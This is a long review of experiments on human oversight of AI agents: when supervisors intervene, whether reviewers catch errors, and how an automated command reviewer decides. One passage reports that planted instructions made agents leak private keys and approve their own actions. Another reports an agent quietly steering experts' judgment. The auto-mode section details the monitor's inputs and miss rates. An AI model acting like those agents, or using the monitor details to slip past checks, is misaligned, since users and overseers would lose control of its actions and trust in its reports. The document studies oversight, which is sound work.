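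The simulated user could comment on the plan, help when asked, and supply an answer if the team produced none. The researchers did not test these separately, but requests for help can explain only part of the gain. With the stronger model, the team asked for help in only 4.3 percent of tasks. Even if every request had turned a failure into a success, that would account for about 4 of the 12 points gained. The rest must have come from comments on the plan, the simulated user's own answers, or chance. In the version with the human-written plans, the simulated user gave the final answer in 18 percent of tasks, which suggests that much of the gain may have come from the simulated user doing the team's work rather than overseeing it.

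They call these gains a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since a real person can step in at any time. The alarm task gives reason to doubt this, because real people also step in when nothing is wrong.

Twelve people then used the system for an hour each, running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. The study had no comparison group, so it shows what people did at each stage but not how much stepping in helped. Participants often edited plans to add preferences the agents could not have known. They took over the browser when they saw mistakes, and four wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there. Six thought the prompt for adding an item to a shopping cart was unnecessary, while four wanted prompts for payments. One participant noticed that the aquarium prices did not come from the official website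 but trusted them anyway. Later experiments with Magentic-UI, including *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), measured how well people find such errors.

The security test used 24 attacks, including fake browser updates and planted instructions, and none succeeded against the normal configuration. With the protections switched off, planted instructions made the agents leak private keys and log in to their own interface to approve their own actions. The test is good evidence that the protections work as a whole, but only weak evidence that human approval helped, because the normal configuration also kept the agents in isolated software environments and gave them a browser without the user's logins. Even an approved action could not have reached the sensitive material.

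### Comments at each stage of a research project

A research project has more stages than a web task, and a flaw in an early stage can ruin all the work that follows. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes a team of agents, with roles such as doctoral student and professor, that reviews the literature, plans a study, prepares data, runs experiments, interprets the results and writes a paper. In autonomous mode, a person supplies only the research idea. In co-pilot mode, a researcher reviews the work after each stage and either lets the team continue or gives it comments and has it repeat the stage.

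Outside reviewers gave the co-pilot papers an average of 4.38 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for autonomous papers from the same model. Papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, average about 5.9 on that scale. On four-point scales, the co-pilot papers scored 0.75 higher for technical quality and 0.48 higher for soundness, but nearly the same for significance and contribution.

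The comparison is small. The co-pilots' average ratings all fall on quarter points, which suggests that only four researchers took part, each guiding two papers. The researchers chose the topics for half of those papers, while all the autonomous papers were on set topics. The researchers also reported difficulty getting the agents to do exactly what they had in mind. The result shows that guidance may help, but because the researchers commented after every stage, it doesn't show which comments made the difference.

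*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to directly comparing stages in a team of agents. The agents work through 23 stages, from choosing a question to checking the citations. The researchers ran the same ten topics in seven modes, which differed in the stages at which the team received guidance. Modes with guidance at the same stage received the same input there. The researchers counted a paper as acceptable if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

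| Where the team received guidance | Valid papers | Average score of valid papers | Acceptable papers from 10 topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Three early stages (literature, hypotheses, experiment design) | 8 | 4.3 | 3 |
| Three late stages (analysis, draft, final check) | 6 | 5.1 | 3 |
| Literature, experiment design and final check | 10 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.9 | 3 |
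| Six selected points, early and late | 8 | 7.3 | 7 |
| Every stage | 10 | 5.2 | 5 |

Early guidance alone and late guidance alone each produced three acceptable papers, one more than no guidance. Splitting the same number of interventions between the early and late stages produced five. Liu and colleagues explain that the two kinds of guidance fix different faults. On one topic, early guidance cut an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to a feasible 60. Late guidance kept the conclusions within what the experiments had measured, but it could not supply results the team had never obtained.

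Another topic shows why both mattered. The team was comparing methods for choosing between statistical models, and without guidance it reported the same result, zero, for all eight methods. An automated check accepted the zeros because the program had produced them. With guidance at the six selected points, the team had to check whether the methods gave different outcomes, and its final paper reported real differences.

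Guidance at every stage did worse than guidance at six points, which is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that approvals at unimportant stages added noise. The difference could also be due to chance, since each mode ran only once per topic. In a separate test without guidance, choosing the best of three runs raised the average score from 4.0 to 5.6, which is more than the difference between most of the modes. The paper also gives two counts of interventions for the six-point mode, 6 and 19, so the gain per intervention is unclear.

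Another weakness is that the benchmark uses a language model as judge, at least for the experiments. In *Agent Laboratory*, automated reviewers gave papers an average score of 6.1, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8. A lenient judge does not necessarily favor one mode over another, but human ratings would make the ranking more convincing.

### Doctors reviewing a medical team

A small medical study, *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), measured what doctors add after a team of agents has finished. The agents play nurses, physicians and specialists in a hospital-like hierarchy and can pass a case up to a higher tier. Six doctors each worked through 20 triage cases, which involve deciding who gets treatment and how urgently. For each case, they first made their own decision, then saw the agents' assessments and final recommendation, rated them and could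 comment.

The system alone answered 8 of the 20 cases correctly, and 12 after it incorporated the doctors' feedback. The doctors alone averaged 51.8 percent, or about 10 cases. The feedback corrected four wrong answers and did not make any right answers wrong. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if feedback were as likely to make an answer wrong as to correct it, all four changes would be in the same direction one time in eight.

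Asking the doctors to decide before they saw the agents' recommendation may have helped, but the study had no group that saw the recommendation first. It supports reviewing the agents' result over not reviewing it, but can't show whether an earlier review would have been better, because no group intervened before the agents had finished.

The doctors agreed moderately on whether a case needed human oversight (0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all on whether the final recommendation was appropriate (0.26) or whether the system had dealt with the safety risks (−0.10). The agents tended to request human review when their stated confidence was high, mostly in cases they considered high-risk. A rule that escalates only low-confidence answers, like the one in READY, would have missed many of these cases.

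Kim and colleagues' larger results come from tests without doctors, in which removing the lowest-tier agents reduced safety most. This finding is about where to put automated checks and does not show that people should also step in first.

### Correcting messages and answering questions midway

A person could step in between the plan and the result by correcting what one agent tells another. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that lets a user pause a team, message any agent, or return to an earlier point, edit a message and rerun the work from there. The Magentic-UI users who wanted to redo a completed step were asking for much the same thing.

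*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tests how much such corrections could achieve when the experimenters already know where the error is. An agent received another agent's faulty work with one of several notes attached. A note that correctly located the error helped most, a general warning helped less, and a note pointing to the wrong place did not help. For the rent report, "check the second figure against the official table" should therefore work better than "be careful with the numbers".

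Removing a message altogether is riskier. On BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, removing a faulty message raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, while removing a sound one lowered it by at least 20.7 points. About two in three of the removed messages must therefore be faulty to avoid lowering accuracy overall. On another benchmark, removing faulty messages helped so little that 94 percent would have to be faulty. In the earlier example of 200 rent reports, 12 of the supervisor's 21 rejections (57 percent) were justified. If a supervisor judged messages no more accurately than that, removing them would lower overall accuracy on both benchmarks.

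Wrong human input can also mislead a team directly. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026), a team of medical agents diagnosed 50 percent of cases correctly without help, 48 percent with incorrect hints, 56 percent with a correct hint about the type of disease, and 60 percent with a correct hint that included reasons. But with correct hints, the agent playing the doctor also settled on a diagnosis early more often, sometimes without consulting the specialists, so good advice at one stage can remove a check at a later one.

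How long a person can wait to supply information an agent lacks depends on what is missing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using individual agents on long tasks rather than teams. When agents received missing information about the goal early enough, they solved 78 percent of tasks in at least one of three attempts. Once they had done 10 percent of the work, receiving it had almost no benefit. Information about the inputs, such as which table to use, still helped somewhat until about halfway. Clarifying anything after the midpoint gave worse results than never asking, presumably because the agent had to undo work or combine two incompatible approaches.

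In 300 unscripted sessions, none of the leading models asked within the best window. Some asked too often, in up to 52 percent of sessions, and others never asked.

People who choose when to step in may also do so late. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people and language models watched a student reason through a problem and decided when to help. People stepped in less often than the models, and on average about 74 percent of the way through, compared with 24 percent for the models. Waiting may be sensible with a student, who learns by struggling, but a supervisor with the same habit would miss both of Gulati and colleagues' windows. The gap also suggests that simulated overseers may step in earlier than real people would.

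No published experiment seems to have had live supervisors step in at the plan, the handoffs, the approval prompts and the final review of the same agent team, with the same errors at each stage. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compares confirming an agent's work at intermediate points with confirming it only at the end. Its simulation fixes how long the agent takes and how accurate it is, so differences between the two conditions should come from when people check rather than from chance differences between runs. The study used shopping, image editing and a cooking game, but the same approach could work for a team of agents if researchers also recorded how the agents respond to each correction.

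### Which stage each result favors

| Evidence | Agents | Source of the input | Stage favored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues | One agent | 248 people | Planning if the plan lacks a step, execution if a sound plan goes wrong |
| Mozannar and colleagues, GAIA test | Team | Simulated user | Mostly planning or supplying the answer, not help midway |
| *Agent Laboratory* | Team | A few researchers | None in particular, but comments after every stage beat none |
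| Liu and colleagues | Team | Same guidance in each mode | Early and late stages together |
| Kim and colleagues | Team | Six doctors | Review of the result, the only stage tested |
| *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* | Team | Researchers who knew the errors | Handoffs, if the correction is specific and right |
| Gulati and colleagues | One agent | Missing task information | The first tenth for goals, the first half for inputs |

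Differences in the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Stepping in is useful once a person can see the fault and before the agents have built too much on it, and that point varies by task. A reviewer can spot a missing transaction in the plan, but can't spot a badly chosen itinerary until the agent has chosen it. An unworkable experiment needs correcting before it runs, and an exaggerated conclusion can only be corrected after someone has written it.

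The source of the input probably matters as much as the task. The largest gains in these studies came from input known to be good, such as a human-written solution or the exact location of an error. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had to decide for themselves whether anything was wrong. Most trusted the flawed plans, and some made sound plans worse. Even at a well-chosen stage, the supervisor still has to recognize the error.

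## Experiments on review: do people find the errors in agents' work?

In recent experiments, people reviewing finished work found about half of the wrong answers from a web-browsing system and fixed 39 percent of the hidden faults in a coding agent's programs. They were often confident about work where they had missed something.

### One missed error, step by step

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's prototype agent team. They saw one combined trace, so the studies don't test whether people can follow an error from one agent to another.

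The first study used the pizza, tuna-recipe and aquarium tasks from the earlier Magentic-UI study, and apparently the same sessions. Although participants could step in and try again, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium comparisons.

The aquarium question asked how much a family with two adults and children aged 5 and 2 would save by buying annual passes if it visited four times in a year. The sensible procedure is to look up the prices of passes and daily tickets, multiply the ticket prices by four and subtract the cost of the passes. In six attempts, the system could not find the youth ticket price and used an estimate instead. If that estimate were $5 too high, the answer would overstate the saving by $20 for each child who needs a youth ticket, even if every later step were correct.

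Only three of those six participants noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the right answer. The system had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents can pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because of a question from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if the answer seemed odd. When the saving was a plausible size, they had no reason to look further, and those who did had to find one step in a trace they described as verbose and repetitive. Reading the trace would not always have revealed the error. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items being added to the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

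A supervisor who reads only a lead agent's summary is probably worse off than someone who can see the trace. Suppose the researcher can't open this year's official rent table and estimates 1,420 euros from a site that advertises apartments. It records this in its notes, but the coder needs only a number, and the lead agent reports an 18 percent rise and successful tests. The supervisor may ask whether the method was sound, and it will seem so, because the team found two medians, computed the change and tested the program. Three of the six people whose aquarium answer relied on an estimate missed it even with the trace in front of them, and this supervisor would have to open the researcher's transcript to have any chance of seeing the estimate. Asking which numbers an agent estimated, and where the others came from, would be more useful than asking whether the method was sound.

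### Do shorter displays help?

If people miss errors in long traces, a better summary might help them find more. The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished tasks, and participants could still read the full trace with each. They judged whether the system's answer was right, wrong or impossible to confirm from the information shown.

| Display | Content | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
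| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | The main steps in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the system's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who used the flowchart, which focuses most on the process, caught the fewest wrong answers. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. The specification shifts attention to whether the answer meets each requirement and what the system assumed.

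The ranking is weak evidence, though. The gap between the flowchart and the specification is 6 judgments out of 23, and each display had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. The specification also took longer, partly because people went back to the full trace more often. Participants liked the full trace least on average, but those who also ranked the displays for checking put it first.

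The researchers made these summaries by hand and deliberately followed the trace even where it was false. If the system had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement, the checklist showed it as met. A lead agent's summary has the same weakness, since a tick beside "figures verified" may only repeat a helper's claim.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the final study, the researchers built a new interface that combined the full trace with the checklist and the list of assumptions, and added links to the relevant screenshots and websites. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

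Overall accuracy was 73 percent with the ordinary trace and 77 percent with the new interface, a difference of 2 judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new interface did not help them catch more errors. The difference came from two right answers that participants had rejected when using the ordinary trace.

It did seem to help people find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

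The paper reports these differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the spread of the data:

*g* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂)/*s* × (1 − 3/(4*N* − 9)).

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages, *s* is the combined standard deviation and *N* is the total number of observations. The last factor corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate the effect. For errors that people found, the difference of −41 seconds divided by a standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives −0.67. Correcting for 26 observations changes this to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

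| Outcome | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, errors found | −0.65 | About −1.5 to 0.1 |
| Confidence, errors missed | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The large *g* for confidence is not necessarily reliable, because it is based on 11 missed errors with each display and its interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one. The gain in speed is also uncertain, and it was only 12 seconds over all answers.

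The same goes for the finding that detection did not improve. If we treat every judgment as independent, finding 13 of 24 errors with each display is compatible with a true difference of about 28 percentage points in either direction. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 54 to 64 percent, a study would need about 375 wrong answers per display. Studies with 12 people are good for discovering what kinds of errors people miss and how they explain their decisions, but they can't show that one display is slightly better than another.

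The possible rise in false confidence still deserves a larger test, because a supervisor who misses an error but feels certain has no reason to open the official table or ask a colleague, as an unsure one might. The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed to the false confidence.

### Hidden faults in an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a larger experiment on whether people notice faults without a warning. They had 36 people complete six short Python programming tasks with one coding agent, not a team. Before handing in each program, participants had to pass automated checks, which they knew covered only basic functions. Each person met three conditions twice:

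- **No defect:** the agent's code was correct and passed the checks.
- **Silent defect:** the code broke a requirement but still passed the checks.
- **Blatant defect:** the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. The rate depended heavily on the defect. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from members' charges, but it ignored the refunds. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would have shown a balance of $50 instead of zero, and 9 of 12 participants fixed this defect. Another program was supposed to merge overlapping class times in the same room, but it also merged a class ending at 10:00 with one starting at 10:00, because the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Only 1 of 12 participants fixed it. A different choice of defects could therefore have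 produced a very different average.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived, behavioral and effective oversight to explain the misses. Perceived oversight is how people rate their thoroughness and confidence. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did to evaluate the work, such as reading the code, running tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

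In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required checks, but many of their efforts could not have exposed the fault.

| Step reached | Cases | Why other cases stopped before this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 | 6 relied on those checks alone |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 did only generic checking, and 2 fixed the defect another way |
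| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 looked for a different fault |
| Recognized the defect | 30 | 5 did not see what the evidence meant |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | 4 tried but did not succeed |

Most of the loss came from generic checking, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In the rent report, asking the lead agent whether it is sure would be one such check. Five people had evidence of the fault on their screens but missed it, so showing a supervisor the right record may not be enough.

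People's confidence ratings were almost no help in identifying the defects they had failed to resolve. In 34 of the 43 cases in which people failed to resolve the defect (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed. A manager could therefore learn something when a supervisor says they checked one report less carefully than usual, but not from comparing two supervisors' ratings.

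People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair itself rather than review. More time was also not enough on its own, since almost everyone missed the defect in the class-times program despite spending an average of 8.7 minutes on it, while most people fixed the refund program, which took 6.1 minutes. Successful reviewers also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successes from failures.

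Knowledge of the subject helped more than familiarity with agents. Self-described beginners in Python resolved 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found a similar pattern among 20 professionals who used one agentic tool for a data-science hiring test. People who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the output closely, but they finished less of the test.

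### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done. In the second round, people resolved 51 percent of the silent defects, up from 28 percent. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of those checks produced evidence of the defect, and people recognized that evidence more often. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result lends some support to the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues to plant errors and tell overseers which ones they missed.

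A failed check had a less clear effect. People resolved about 4 in 10 silent defects whether or not they had already met a blatant defect. The exact order may have mattered, however, since people resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came immediately after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 (9.1 percent) when they completed one correct task in between.

This is consistent with the idea that a failure makes people more careful and a single success makes them less careful again. But the lower figure comes from only six people, and the silent defect was always in the last of the three tasks in their round, so tiredness could have contributed. The groups also had different tasks, although the gap in their results remained after a statistical adjustment for task difficulty. The result is suggestive at most, and too weak to base a schedule of warnings on yet.

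### When neither answer is wrong

A reviewer may also have to judge choices that have no correct answer, such as whether the rent report should cover all tenancies or only new ones. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents a randomized trial of whether experts make such choices themselves when working with an agent.

In a trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. Each specialist worked with one coding agent, Claude Code, and recommended whether to expand the program or end it. The analysis required four decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) gives the example of whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost.

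The participants didn't know that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each decision and for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data intact and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

A coin flip decided which option the agent favored in each analytical decision. Participants chose that option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. They chose a given option 86 percent of the time when the agent favored it and about 14 percent when it favored the alternative, so reversing the coin flips would have changed, on balance, about 72 decisions in 100.

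The agent's assigned position on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But its positions on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. This exploratory analysis suggests that the agent influenced the conclusion mainly through the earlier decisions, which a supervisor who reviews only the conclusion would not see.

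Afterwards, more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. A manager who read those justifications would probably believe an expert had weighed the options independently.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error, and some participants may have found its argument convincing. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether people were persuaded or just went along. The agent may also have helped. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports serious flaws in 6 percent of analyses done with the agent and 55 percent of those done without it, with median times of 65 and 90 minutes. An agent can thus improve the technical quality of the work while taking over much of the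 judgment. Losing that human judgment is a problem for oversight if an organization counts the expert's approval as an independent opinion.

IT之家 also reports that the researchers suggest having the agent present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the person's view before giving its own. In an agent team, the lead agent would first have to bring the choice to the supervisor. If the research agent settles on new tenancies without saying so, the supervisor receives a single percentage and can't tell that there was a choice to make.

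### When a person improves on the agent

A reviewer who misses most errors could still be useful if they fix more errors than they introduce. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis mentioned earlier in connection with READY, covers 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. Most of them studied people who received advice from a single AI system, rather than agents or teams.

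A person and an AI together did better than the person alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). The second comparison is demanding, because an organization doesn't always know in advance which of the two is better, and some work legally requires a person. But it is the right way to test the assumption that adding a human reviewer must make an AI system more accurate.

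The averages combine two situations with very different results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface for several tasks.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
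| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The combined accuracy of a person and an AI equals the AI's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which the person corrects a wrong answer, minus the share in which they replace a right one. In 100 bird photographs, the AI made 27 errors, so people must have corrected at least 17 of them to reach 90 percent. With the hotel reviews, people replaced right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The Python results are consistent with this, but they can't show the net effect of review on silent defects, because all of that code was faulty to begin with and people had no right answers to replace.

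The type of task also mattered. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone on decisions between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and somewhat better on creating open-ended content (*g* = 0.19), though this gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

Most of these experiments predate today's generative AI, so the same researchers repeated the analysis in October 2026. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35), although the second figure comes from only 54 experiments. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Unlike in the earlier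 analysis, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone. These are associations between studies, and the tasks that people and AI divided may have differed in other ways.

*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of people supervising several agents. AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A separate agent, built on another company's model, rechecked its own samples of 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even if this agent catches every such error, its result is compatible with errors in up to about 10 percent of papers, by the arithmetic used earlier for a perfect record.

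For the rent report, the two meta-analyses support giving the supervisor a separate job over having them approve each of the agents' decisions. The supervisor could open the official table, decide which tenancies to count and judge whether an 18 percent rise is believable, while the agents write the program and check its arithmetic. But both analyses measure average performance, mostly on tasks where a mistake leads to one wrong answer. A supervisor who slightly lowers the accuracy of routine reports could still be worth having if they stop the publisher from uploading the tenants' addresses.

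## Experiments and product data: do people stop dangerous actions?

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, about six in seven people approved a clearly dangerous command. The company presents the result in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) as part of its case for replacing approval prompts with an automated reviewer.

A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 percent). Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands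 (89 percent).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The person and auto mode disagreed about 806 commands, and auto mode was right about 800 of them. People also added very little as a second check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, but a person would have had to decide on every prompt.

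Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17 percent of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5 percent of the time, a rate at which review was barely worthwhile in the earlier example with invented costs. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention after many approval prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. People who click without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, which could account for part of the drop.

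The testers answered prompts from a single coding agent. A team's supervisor would probably tire sooner, because five agents that raise ten prompts each produce 50 prompts, and the supervisor knows less about the work behind each prompt.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

The test setting could have made people more or less likely to stop the dangerous command. A tester has little reason to protect an environment that holds nothing of value, and may reasonably assume that no command can do harm there. Developers whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The researchers had also swapped the command in, so it probably had little to do with the task and should have stood out to anyone who read it.

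The test was probably easy for auto mode, because a clearly dangerous command that no user asked for is the simplest kind to block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports a harder test from March, on 52 risky actions that agents had actually attempted inside the company. Auto mode missed 17 percent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. Some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them, so people do catch some dangerous actions in real work.

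Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the 1,053 testers saw. If there were 20, auto mode's 89 percent would depend on its judgment of 20 commands, however many people took part. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent and customers get more work out of one that doesn't stop to ask.

These doubts are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but they make 13.6 percent a poor estimate of what an attentive engineer would catch on a system they care about.

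### People approve commands but reject plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's prompts for individual actions in ordinary use. Even careful reviewers could approve this many. If 1 action in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. By contrast, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more informative because it suggests that people will refuse proposals in the same interface.

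Rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily prevent harm, since the user may have wanted something else. People also trusted most of the flawed plans in the experiment by He and colleagues. But the difference suggests people engage much more with what an agent is trying to do than with the commands it uses.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a survey of 203 developers. When asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65 percent named a misunderstood task or a wrong direction, 54 percent a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51 percent changes beyond the request. Only 34 percent named a risky or destructive command.

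Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. This habit was more common among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents (70 percent) than among those who did not (43 percent), so telling supervisors about the risks may not be enough. Wu and colleagues relied on volunteers' reports of their own behavior and did not observe them at work.

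People fail to stop some dangerous actions partly because the prompt doesn't give them enough information to judge the action. In 31 of the 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt may name a script without showing its contents. A plan is easier to check because it is usually in ordinary language, so a person can compare it with what they wanted.

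Claude Code approves team members' plans automatically, so a team's supervisor gets no chance to reject them. The supervisor sees only prompts to approve individual commands, and people almost always approve those.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's data from real sessions are closer to everyday work but harder to interpret. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on.

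At that level or above, 6.3 percent of the flagged manual sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of the flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its safety systems flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose 100,000 sessions ran in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. Auto mode would lose its advantage if its sessions were flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, which may be unlikely but is possible.

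Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic's March article warned against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. If people followed that advice, manual sessions more often involved systems where an agent could do serious damage. On the other hand, the comparison may make auto mode look worse because its sessions can run longer without interruption, giving the agent more chances to cause harm.

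Many users in manual mode had also set rules that let commands run without a prompt, so a person did not read every command. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using the product, and it provides little evidence about attentive human review. A trial that randomly assigned similar users to each mode and counted harm across all their sessions would provide much clearer evidence.

### How the automated reviewer decides

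Auto mode lets the agent read files, and edit files inside the project, without review. A language model reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and starting another agent. Anthropic explains that this reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files that the agent has read, where an outsider could have planted instructions.

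The reviewer compares the action with a list of more than 20 rules, which cover actions such as irreversible deletion and sending internal data outside the organization. It then looks for exceptions and considers whether the user authorized the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized. By this standard, a request to publish the rent report would not authorize the publisher to upload the tenant survey with it.

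To save time, the reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it would have blocked. The table gives the March results.

| | Quick judgment alone | With the longer second look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary actions blocked, per 10,000 | 850 | 40 |
| Real risky actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

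The second check removes most false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because an agent that stopped 850 times in 10,000 actions would be almost as tiresome as one that asked for permission.

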